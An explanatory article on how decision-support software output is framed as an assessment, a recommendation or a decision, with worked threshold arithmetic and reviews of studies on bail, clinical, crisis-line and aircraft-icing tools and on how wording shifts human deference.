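# Labeling algorithmic output as a recommendation, an assessment or a decision

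## What separates an assessment, a recommendation and a decision

Many professionals now work with software that processes a case and returns a result. A hospital doctor sees a patient's estimated risk, a judge sees a defendant's estimated chance of missing court, and a loan officer sees an applicant's score. The result may reach the professional as a description of the case, as advice on what to do, or as a step the software has already taken, which the professional can at most undo. A role label is the wording or official status that presents the result in one of these ways. If a hospital renames its "sepsis score" the "sepsis recommendation", it changes the role label even if the software stays the same.

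Researchers and regulators study these labels because a label might affect how readily professionals go along with a tool, how much authority the tool seems to have, and whom people blame when a case goes badly. It is hard to tell whether labels have these effects, partly because the software, or the rules for ignoring it, usually change at the same time as the label.

An **assessment** describes a case without naming an action. Examples are a 12% risk of infection, a flag on a scan, or the word "moderate" next to a defendant's name. A **recommendation** names an action, such as admitting a patient or releasing a defendant, and leaves the choice to a person. A **decision**, which a person or software can make, settles what happens to the person or case unless someone reverses it. The test is what happens if no one does anything further. A loan application is still open after a recommendation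 to refuse it, but after a decision to refuse it the applicant has no loan.

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act covers their software, draw similar distinctions. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation is a suggestion, such as which candidate to hire, that people then evaluate, but "if these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions." The same output, "Hire candidate 14", is therefore a recommendation if a recruiter has to read it first and a decision if the software sends out the offer automatically. "Decision" here covers only outcomes that a system produces without any human intervention. This is narrower than ordinary usage, which includes a judge's bail order, and other laws use still other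 definitions.

### Four settings and four stages

The economist Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, arranges the possible arrangements between people and algorithms along a line, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

1. People decide with no algorithmic information.
2. People decide after seeing an algorithm's prediction.
3. People decide after seeing a prediction and a recommendation.
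4. A rule built on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

The middle two settings can look alike from outside, as lending shows. An algorithm may estimate how likely an applicant is to default. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the firm may then recommend refusing applicants above a certain risk, while an employee still makes the final decision. In mental health care, a similar tool estimates how likely a person is to harm themselves or others, and a professional uses the estimate in deciding whether to hospitalize them. People would say that staff in both fields "use an algorithm", which could describe either setting 2 or setting 3.

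Albright complains that research has blurred them too. Some studies test whether an algorithm alone would beat human judges, which compares setting 1 with setting 4. Others give people an algorithm and measure what changes, which compares setting 1 with either 2 or 3, depending on what the tool displayed. If people in the second kind of study change their behavior, the cause could be the new prediction or the new advice. Kentucky's bail judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations in June 2011, so the effect of the advice could be separated from the effect of the predictions. The judges' decisions shifted after the recommendations were added.

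*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages of a task that a machine can take over: gathering information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. On a hospital ward, software might collect a patient's pulse and blood pressure, compute a risk from them, select "call the emergency team" as the response, and page the team. An assessment belongs to the analysis stage, and a recommendation belongs to the selection stage.

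Each stage also comes in degrees, and the older scheme includes a distinction that the four settings lack. Software that selects an action can propose it and wait for approval, or announce it and go ahead after thirty seconds unless somebody vetoes it. In the second design the output is a decision, whatever its label, because the software acts if nobody responds. Both designs might still pass for setting 3, and a manufacturer could call both outputs recommendations, because a person can prevent the action in either case.

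The stages also have a weakness, because an output's stage depends on whose task we consider. Suppose software reads a heart tracing and reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For a cardiologist choosing a treatment, the report is analysis, one more fact about the patient. For a screening clinic whose only job is to say whether the condition is present, the software has selected the answer.

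### How 12% becomes "admit" or "send home"

Turning an assessment into a recommendation requires a judgment of how good or bad the possible results are, and no amount of data about the case can supply that judgment.

A tool estimates a patient's risk of a serious infection at 12%. The doctor can admit the patient for treatment or send the patient home. Admitting a patient who has the infection brings a benefit of B, and admitting one who does not causes a harm of C, measured in the same unit. Of 100 patients like this one, 12 have the infection and 88 do not, so admitting them all brings a benefit of 12 × B and a harm of 88 × C. If B = 9 and C = 1, the benefit is 108 and the harm is 88, so admission is worthwhile. If B = 4 and C = 1, the benefit is only 48, so admission is not worthwhile.

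For any risk p, admission pays when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, that is

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the tool switches from one recommendation to the other. With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and the patient at 12% falls above it. If B is 4 instead, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and the same patient falls below it, so the same assessment leads to the opposite recommendation. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) derived this rule for physicians in *Therapeutic Decision Making*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so doubling both does not change it.

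Real thresholds come from the same kind of calculation. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (*BMC Medicine*) assigns a loss to each of four possible outcomes: 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for a disease that doctors find and treat (including the loss from the intervention itself), 5 for an unneeded intervention, and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. Intervening therefore reduces the loss by 80 for a sick patient and increases it by 5 for a healthy one, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. A patient who dreads the treatment might add 15 to the loss from every intervention, needed or not. The reduction then falls to 65, the increase rises to 20, and the threshold becomes 20/85, or about 24%. Someone with a 12% risk should accept the intervention under the first set of losses and refuse it under the second.

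One can check a prediction against events. If the tool is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 patients with a score of 12% will turn out to have the infection. A recommendation can rest on a good prediction and still be wrong for the person who receives it, because it reflects someone else's judgment of how bad each kind of error would be. If a doctor refuses to follow "admit", the record of the case will look the same whether the doctor doubts the 12% or accepts it but thinks that the hospital worries too little about unnecessary admissions.

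In Kentucky, the threshold for recommending release was a matter of state policy. The risk tool there asked twelve yes-or-no questions and gave a score of up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Under the 2011 law, release without money bail was recommended for everyone who scored below 14. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already granting such releases, and that a cut-off of 2 would have meant recommending fewer. All three cut-offs are equally consistent with the scores. The choice of 14 reflected the legislature's aim of having fewer people in jail. Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping" from predictions to actions, meaning that it includes a view about what ought to happen.

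The choice of threshold can also distort research. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports simulations with the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score that adds up points for nine risk factors. At lower thresholds within the range from 3 to 6, the tool pointed to detention more often, and its measured effect on judges' decisions shrank. The judges were simulated, so the size of the effect depends on how the researchers modeled their responses. Still, the result suggests that two trials of nominally the same tool could reach different answers about its influence merely because two jurisdictions set different thresholds.

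### Wording, content and the cost of an override

Replacing an assessment with a recommendation tends to change several things at once. The wording changes from descriptive, stating how things are, to prescriptive, stating what to do. The content changes because the output now includes a threshold. What happens to a professional who overrides the output, meaning one who chooses to depart from it, often changes too. Each of these can change without the others, as the example of the patient at 12% shows.

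| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Risk 12%. This is above the hospital's admission line of 10%." | "Admit. Risk 12%, above the hospital's admission line of 10%." |
| Content | "Risk 12%." | "Risk 12%. This is above the hospital's admission line of 10%." |
| Cost of an override | "Admit." One click dismisses it. | "Admit." Dismissing it takes a written reason and a senior doctor's signature. |

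In the wording row, the doctor has the same facts before and after. The bare command might convey a little extra, such as how strongly the hospital feels. Wording and content are probably never perfectly separable, but an experimenter can come close to separating them. In the content row, no one has told the doctor to do anything, but the doctor has learned the hospital's position on admissions, which might well change what happens to the patient.

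A display that shows only "admit" also leaves out information, since a patient at 11% and a patient at 90% look alike. Assessments can lose detail too. Kentucky's judges heard the risk level over the phone but never the points, so a defendant with 6 points and one with 13 were both "moderate". The levels ranked moderate as riskier than low but didn't show how many moderate-risk defendants in a hundred would miss court or be arrested again.

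The burden of overriding a recommendation is the easiest of these changes to overlook, because it may not appear on the screen. Part of the burden is procedural, such as clicks, forms and signatures. In Kentucky the procedure was trivial, because a judge who wanted to set money bail against the recommendation only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the line. Another part is the risk to a professional's career. Someone who departs from advice and turns out to be wrong has to answer for it alone, while someone who followed the advice can point to whoever issued it. Albright thinks this is what mattered to the judges.

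A tool can also create such exposure without recommending anything. Albright reports that a school therapist wondered how a professional could just let someone go once a tool had rated that person high risk. Although the tool had produced only an assessment, the therapist easily saw which action would be hard to defend afterwards.

An institution that wants its staff to think for themselves would need to know which of the three is influencing them. If it is the wording, rewriting the screen could fix the problem. If it is the threshold, softer wording will do little while the threshold stays the same. If staff fear the consequences of overriding the output, the institution would need to change its rules on paperwork and blame, and changing the screen would hardly help.

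### Agreement is not yet deference

Deference means following an output when one would otherwise have chosen differently. Counting how often professionals do what a tool recommends overstates deference, because the count includes cases where they would have made the same choice without the tool.

Suppose a tool recommends admission for 100 patients, and the doctors would have admitted 80 of them without it. With the tool, they admit those 80 and 10 more. Their decisions match the recommendation in 90% of cases, but for 80 of the patients the recommendation made no difference. In the 20 cases where the doctors would have decided differently, they deferred to the tool in 10 and overrode it in 10, so they deferred 50% of the time. A report could accurately feature either percentage, but readers would form quite different impressions of the doctors.

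Judges in Kentucky were already releasing defendants without money bail in 32% of cases before any recommendation existed, according to Albright. Many of the releases that matched the recommendation after June 2011 would presumably have happened anyway, but simply counting matches would attribute all of them to the recommendation.

To measure deference, researchers need to know what the professional would have done without the output. They can ask for a first judgment, then reveal the output and see who switches, but people who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it than they would be in ordinary work. Researchers can also compare similar cases with and without the output. This leaves the work undisturbed but gives only an average, so it can't show which doctor deferred on which patient.

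Cases where a tool's output conflicts with the professional's judgment are the informative ones. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies. Participants made initial decisions on limited information, and often questioned them when a recommendation conflicted. Some still decided wrongly after receiving a correct recommendation, so too little deference can hurt a patient, as can too much.

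People can also defer in more than one way. Doyle (2024), quoted in *Recommended Selves* (2026), limits "pure deference" to taking a recommendation "at face value" rather than weighing it with one's other evidence. If two doctors plan to send a patient home and a tool recommends admission, one might admit the patient on the recommendation alone, while the other rereads the chart, finds an overlooked blood result, and then admits. Both have deferred in the wider sense, and their decisions would look the same in the hospital's records. The difference would matter when the tool was wrong, because the doctor who reread the chart would have some chance of noticing.

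## Whether a tool can inform without recommending

A hospital that worries about doctors taking recommendations at face value could remove them, so that the screen shows "12%" but not "admit". *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) examines a philosophical argument for doing this.

The argument is about a kind of responsibility that philosophers call attributability. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's own judgment of what matters, as a lenient judge's rulings express leniency. Attributability differs from accountability, which is about whom to blame or punish, and from answerability, which is about who can explain and justify the decision. A manager who takes the blame for an employee's choice is accountable for it, but the choice is still attributable to the employee. Surveys of whom people blame therefore provide little evidence about attributability.

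In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A recommendation contains value judgments. It assumes an aim, a set of acceptable means, and a way of weighing costs and side effects.
2. A professional who adopts it without understanding and endorsing those judgments may act on someone else's values, which makes the decision less the professional's own.
3. An assessment leaves the value judgments to the professional.
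4. A tool that gives only assessments therefore keeps decisions attributable to the people who make them.

A threshold that turns 12% into "admit" or "send home" builds a value judgment into the recommendation. Recommendations contain value judgments even if nobody sets a threshold. Zeiser describes a tool for breast cancer treatment that learns from physicians' past choices and scores each therapy by how likely physicians would be to choose it. A doctor who follows the highest score inherits those physicians' views on side effects and survival, and has no easy way to find out what those views were.

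To illustrate the second step, Zeiser imagines a recruiter named Susan. She cares about diversity, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and is wary of workaholics. Her software recommends candidates, but she can't see how it weighs experience against education. If she hires the candidate at the top of the list, the choice partly reflects priorities she has never considered. Zeiser argues that even if the software shared all of Susan's priorities, that would be a coincidence, and the choice would still not be fully hers.

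Susan could also regain ownership without giving up recommendations. The software could show her its priorities so that she can endorse or reject them, or let her set them herself. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal for the first approach in medicine. A label would show how a tool behaves on test cases where the answer depends on values, and a hospital might learn from it that a model's answers match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

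The professional's values may also not be the ones that should count. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, discuss a 14-year-old boy who is short but has no known disorder, and who might take growth hormone. The doctor may doubt that a small gain in height justifies two years of daily injections. The boy may think that even two centimeters would be worth it, and the insurer may disagree with both. If the boy's wishes should settle the matter, it is no advantage for the treatment decision to express the doctor's values. Kentucky's release threshold similarly reflected the legislature's priorities rather than those of individual judges. Zeiser accepts that attributability matters more for some decisions than for others. The argument favors assessments only where the professional's own values ought to shape the result.

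### Values inside a description

The third step is the weakest, and Zeiser does not accept it without qualification. Suppose software classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous". That output already depends on values, because the developers had to decide what to detect, whose skin to include in the training data, and whether the tool should work equally well for different groups. It does seem to leave open the value judgment about what to do, since a doctor who believes it can still remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone.

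Even a simple formula involves such choices. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, to measure how well the kidneys filter blood. According to Yu and colleagues, the data behind it came mostly from Black and White participants, and its developers chose to make it match a more laborious direct measurement as closely as possible. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for whether a patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but critics objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended an equation without race. Both equations produce an estimate rather than a recommendation, but the choice between them could affect when a patient qualifies for a new kidney.

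Zeiser grants that everybody relies on other people's choices, as a doctor does when reading a scientific study. But he thinks machine learning may pose further problems, because its developers make value judgments at several stages and sometimes rely on intuition instead of a formal method.

**A flag can hide a threshold.** Suppose the mole software computes a probability and displays "potentially cancerous" whenever it exceeds 10%. Choosing 10% involves the same kind of value judgment as choosing the threshold for a recommendation. A doctor looking at a mole with a probability of 9% sees no flag and may never learn that another hospital, with a lower threshold, would have flagged it. In one respect a flag is worse than an open recommendation such as "remove the mole", because it looks like a plain fact and is less likely to prompt the doctor to ask whether removal is worth it.

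The natural fix is to show the doctor the 9% estimate. Lecture slides from Stanford University summarize an old philosophical debate about this. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to others. The opposing view is that when accepting a hypothesis has practical consequences, the decision to accept it should depend partly on how harmful an error would be. Jeffrey's advice works well for the mole, since a doctor who sees the number can apply a different cut-off. Showing the number still involves a value judgment, because somebody had to decide that the estimate was accurate enough to show to doctors.

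The choice of what to predict can matter more than any threshold. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial tool that predicted patients' future health care costs to help health systems find those who needed extra care. Health systems spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

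This problem came from using cost to stand for need. Showing the exact score would not have solved it, since the score could be a good estimate of cost. An accurate label, such as "predicted spending" rather than "health risk", might have helped by giving staff a reason to ask whether spending was what they cared about.

**Sometimes only one action seems to follow from an assessment.** Hospital staff who see "high risk of cardiac arrest within the hour" don't also need to be told to call the emergency team. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) calls this an implicit recommendation and gives the example of a doctor who interprets a high-risk assessment as a recommendation to order a test. In the paper's mathematical model, the decision-maker suffers an extra loss for departing from the action that the risk score favors, and the loss grows as the score gives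 less support to the action chosen. Such a decision-maker follows the score too often, even though the tool recommends nothing. The extra loss is an assumption of the model, so the result doesn't show how common this behavior is, but it does fit the school therapist who could not imagine letting someone go after a high-risk rating.

An obvious next step threatens attributability when other actions would be reasonable but the word "high" makes them hard to defend. If the doctor also thinks that a likely cardiac arrest calls for the emergency team, the decision to call the team still expresses the doctor's values.

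### One more step of reasoning

A defender of assessments can concede all this and say the difference is one of degree. Zeiser, too, thinks a decision can be more or less attributable to someone, depending on how much the person understands about the tool and how closely its values match their own. A doctor can follow "admit" without thinking about whether admission is worth it, but a doctor who sees "12%" still has to choose what to do, and may then remember that this patient dreads hospitals. In the trauma experiment reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a surgeon who distrusted the tool's recommendations said that many such decisions are "based on values and not data".

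How much the extra step is worth depends on what remains to be settled. The step is trivial with the cardiac arrest, but with the mole there are several sensible options, and choosing among them takes judgment. There may be more cases like the mole than people expect. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the reasons for and against the available options sometimes fail to single out one best action. A recruiter with two excellent and very different candidates has to decide what the company should value. If software names one of them, its output already reflects an answer to that question.

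The step is also only an opportunity, which people may not take. A doctor who admits everyone above 10% out of habit has turned the assessment back into a recommendation, even though the software didn't present it as one. An experiment on crisis calls presents the same output as a flag or as an instruction to examine whether people use the opportunity.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

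An assessment such as "potentially cancerous" still gives the user an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that tools should usually withhold that answer too. He imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software resembles Bluster, and Miller wants more of it to resemble Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach hypothesis-driven support because the user supplies the hypotheses.

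His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against. The doctor can then check melanoma in the same way.

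Zeiser treats "This is basal cell carcinoma" as a description because it leaves the treatment open, but Miller would count it as a recommendation because it answers the question the doctor is trying to answer. Miller's main worry is fixation, where people settle on one answer and stop looking for others. He cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The best performers reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that gives evidence only for its own answer does little to help people work this way.

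Miller's proposed tool shows evidence against the doctor's favored option, which makes it harder to treat one response as obvious. But the tool still needs a hidden cut-off to reduce seven diagnoses to three, and it would produce misleading evidence if it were trained on the wrong target. Miller acknowledges that his design does not help anyone work out what patients or other affected people value.

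He also expects it to take more effort, and admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where an accountable person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study of the approach, also warns that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

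An early study, *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found that people who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the tool than people who received recommendations. But they were slightly more likely to under-rely on it, rejecting correct help.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found no gain in accuracy but a difference in the errors people made. The 290 participants, all members of the public, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI help. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group could explore evidence but got no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

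Accuracy can conceal a change in how much evidence people demand. Suppose one person spots 69% of the themes that are present and wrongly reports 7% of those that are absent, while another spots 93% and wrongly reports 31%. If half the themes are present, both are right 81% of the time, but the second person says "yes" far more readily. Benk and Miller measured this readiness with a standard quantity called the criterion:

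c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of present themes that a person spots, F is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. The first person's criterion is about 0.5 and the second's is about −0.5. A person with a lower criterion needs less evidence to say "yes".

The participants were cautious to begin with, with a criterion of about 1.16. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21. The criterion fell by 0.09 in the group without a recommendation, which could easily be chance. This group was also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group that got only a recommendation.

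These results bear on Zeiser's argument, because how much evidence to demand depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be. Zeiser says that a person's character shows partly in how sure they want to be of the facts. Recommendations seem to have moved that standard, and adding exploration tools did not prevent this. The advantage of withholding the recommendation is uncertain, though, because 0.09 and 0.19 are not far apart when each has a standard error of 0.06. A lower criterion is also not necessarily worse. Zero is neutral, so recommendations made very cautious people somewhat less cautious, which would be bad in a criminal investigation but might be good in cancer screening. Benk and Miller also report that experts were just as susceptible, but these experts were members of the public who knew more about the task.

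The trauma experiment tested a looser version of the idea with clinicians. A display organized the findings about a simulated patient without setting out evidence for and against particular hypotheses. Across 816 decisions by 35 clinicians, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with this display as with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the display also gave a recommendation, the odds were 1.80 times as high as with no AI, a statistically significant improvement. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive. The recommendation also appeared with a risk score, so clinicians received a new assessment and new advice at once. Of the answers clinicians settled on before either appeared, 64% were correct in the cases that would later show a recommendation, against 55% in the cases that would not, so the recommendation may not explain the whole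 improvement.

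## Experiments that state the same output as a description or an instruction

A test of wording has to hold the output fixed and change only the phrasing, which the trauma experiment did not do. Few experiments do this, and the one that comes closest is about calls to a crisis hotline.

### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight invented call summaries, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and contacting the police, and were told to contact the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could put medical staff at risk from a violent man, or put a nonviolent man at risk from the police.

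Each summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim. These details varied at random, so two participants could read the same call about men of different races.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts worked without AI. The other participants were split into four groups, each of which saw the output of one of two language models in one of two wordings. One model was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers had trained the other to suggest it much more often for African-American and Muslim men, using only 2,000 short example sentences. The prescriptive wording was "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the descriptive wording was "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency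 decisions*, participants did not know which model they had, or that a model might be biased.

Adam and colleagues measured how closely people followed the output by dividing the odds of calling the police when the model pointed to the police by the odds when it pointed to medical help. A ratio of 1 means the output made no difference. Suppose 30% of clinicians would call the police about a certain man if the model pointed to medical help. With a ratio of 2.82, about 55% would call them if the model pointed to the police instead. With a ratio of 0.87, about 27% would.

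| Odds ratio for calling the police | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: model points to police | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: model points to police | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Clinicians: African-American rather than Caucasian man | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man rather than religion not mentioned | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
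| Non-experts: African-American rather than Caucasian man | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man rather than religion not mentioned | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Both clinicians and non-experts followed the biased model when its output was phrased as instructions but disregarded it when the output was phrased as flags. Participants in the baseline group showed no detectable bias. Among those who received biased instructions, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man. Among those who received the same model's flags, the odds did not differ reliably by race or religion. Clinical training seems to have offered little protection against the instructions.

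According to MIT EECS, Hammaad Adam's explanation is that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a flag lets people consider the situation for themselves. He suggests that hiring software could label an application "possible lack of experience" instead of "reject this applicant". This would change the information as well as the wording, because the employer would learn a reason and could check it against the résumé.

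The crisis experiment better isolates the effect of wording. Participants already had a rule linking violence to calling the police, so anyone who believed the flag knew which action it supported. They didn't have to justify overriding the model under either wording, so an override took the same effort in both. The wordings still differ in content, because "You should call for police help" implies that the risk is large enough to involve the police, while "Risk of violence" doesn't indicate its size. A participant could accept that there was some risk but think it too small to call them.

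Leaving room for people's own judgment also helps only if that judgment is fair. The summaries stated race and religion outright, for instance that a man had drunk no alcohol because he was a practicing Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a photograph might have brought out biases that the text did not. A flag would give hotline staff who have such biases more room to act on them.

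### What a missing flag conveys

When the model pointed to medical help, participants in the prescriptive groups read explicit advice to send it, while those in the descriptive groups saw no flag. The ratios for instructions therefore compare two opposite pieces of advice, whereas the ratios for flags compare a flag with no flag.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of participants would call the police if they saw no message. A message pointing to the police raises this to 40% in either wording, and advice to send medical help lowers it to 20%. The ratio for instructions is then

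(40/60) ÷ (20/80) = 2.67

If people take no notice of a missing flag, the ratio for flags is

(40/60) ÷ (30/70) = 1.56

In this example the flag and the instruction are equally persuasive, but the ratios are far apart. They are also close to the real ratios for clinicians with the unbiased model, 2.74 and 1.57. The gap between the real ratios could therefore exist even if softer wording had no effect on anyone.

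The clinicians' result with the biased model is harder to explain away, because a flag with any influence should push the ratio above 1, and theirs was 0.87. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found it unreasonable to call the police as often as the biased model implied, since it pointed to the police more often than the unbiased one did. They still followed the instructions, which implied police calls just as often, so the flags may have made it easier for them to act on their doubts. But a model with less obvious errors might not have raised those doubts.

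Withholding a prediction can also influence people. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians treating acute respiratory failure, sometimes with a tool that withheld its inaccurate predictions. Seeing inaccurate predictions made clinicians less accurate, and withholding them recovered some of that loss. However, clinicians who were new to AI became more likely to undertreat patients, while those with experience of it did not.

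The newcomers may have taken silence as reassurance. If participants in the crisis experiment did too, a missing flag worked as mild advice to send medical help, and the asymmetry explains less of the gap. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an explicit message, such as "our model detected no risk of violence", on the calls without a flag.

### How much the crisis experiment can support

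The evidence that the flags weakened the biased model's influence on clinicians is stronger than the evidence that they reduced unequal treatment. Among clinicians given the biased model, the gap between 2.82 and 0.87 is much larger than chance would readily produce. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the fall in their racial disparity, from 1.54 to 1.12, could easily be chance, even though only the first number is statistically significant on its own. The fall from 1.49 to 0.79 for Muslim men is harder to dismiss as chance.

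Flags probably have a drawback as well. Non-experts followed the unbiased model's instructions (2.87) but barely responded to its flags (1.18), so if its advice was good, most of the benefit was lost. The analysis did not score any choice as correct, so it can't show how good the advice was. The model was "unbiased" only in the sense that it treated the groups alike, and such a model could still advise sending the police to the wrong houses.

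The experiment can therefore show that the flags changed whom people sent, but not that the flags improved their decisions. To show that, researchers need a task where they can tell when a decision is wrong.

### Ice on the wing or the tail

Flying in icy conditions is such a task, because an aircraft either stalls or doesn't. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Pilots recover from the two kinds of stall in roughly opposite ways, so their diagnosis matters a great deal.

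*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) summarizes a simulator experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in full in 2001. Twenty-seven commercial pilots were split into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed how to respond. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

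Either display helped when it was right, and either left pilots worse off than no aid when it was wrong. Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. With the two displays taken together, the rate was 18% when the information was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, those rates imply stalls on about 39% of approaches:

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

That is worse than flying without the aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the pilots who had none.

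Inaccurate information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. But Bragg and colleagues think a command display may still be preferable when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They favor a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

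With only nine pilots per group, the size of the difference between the displays' effects is uncertain. The displays also differed in content, since a command gives a pilot who doesn't know how to recover from a tailplane stall information that the word "tail" does not. In a survey from the same research program, 386 airline pilots' answers to questions about icing revealed gaps and misconceptions.

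The status display may also have been easier to check. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that real icing causes, so a pilot could compare the ice location on the display with what the aircraft was doing. To check a command, the pilot would first have to work out which kind of ice it was meant for. This might explain why wrong status information did less harm than wrong commands, although the experiment did not test it.

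### When a description and an instruction tie

If instructions help more when a tool is right and hurt more when it is wrong, the better format depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose people given an instruction decide correctly 90% of the time when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong, while people given a description decide correctly 85% and 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pilots showed the same pattern.

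Let a be the share of cases in which the tool is right. The share of correct decisions is then

- with an instruction: 0.90a + 0.40(1 − a)
- with a description: 0.85a + 0.60(1 − a)

The description and the instruction both lead to 80% correct decisions when the tool is right 80% of the time. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the instruction is better, with 85% correct decisions against 82.5% for the description. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the description is better, with 77.5% against 75%.

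The tie depends only on the differences between the formats. The instruction gains 5 percentage points when the tool is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so the tie is at

20 / (5 + 20) = 80%

An instruction can therefore be the worse choice even for a tool that is usually right, if the tool's errors mislead people badly enough. If people rejected wrong instructions as often as wrong descriptions, the 20 would be zero and the instruction would be better at any level of accuracy.

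This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Suppose mistakes that follow a wrong output do twice as much harm as others, perhaps because people act more decisively on them. The 20 then counts as 40, and the tie moves up to 40/45, or about 89%.

Whether an instruction or a description works better also depends on how accurate the tool is on the cases where people use it. A tool might be right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on difficult cases. In the example, the instruction would lead to better decisions across all cases, but on the difficult ones 70% of decisions would be correct with the instruction and 75% with the description. A hospital could reasonably want instructions for routine patients and descriptions for the rest, if it could tell the two groups apart in advance.

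### What eighteen automation experiments add

The pilots' results are consistent with a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of a machine from least to most automated and correlated these ranks with how well people did. More automation went with better performance in routine operation (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to take over (−0.34).

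Six of the experiments included both machines that analyzed a situation and machines that selected an action. One was the pilot experiment, and another was Crocoll and Coury's 1990 comparison of status information with recommendations. The correlations were stronger in these six, at 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This looks like strong evidence that people become vulnerable when a machine goes from assessing to recommending.

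The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The −0.90 appears to be an average of only two experiments, neither of which is the pilot experiment or Crocoll and Coury's. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because it removes the recommendation and may leave people who have lost track of the situation, whereas bad advice stays on the screen and people may follow it. The meta-analysis also ranked results by whether differences were statistically significant, regardless of their size, and in most of the experiments the participants were students.

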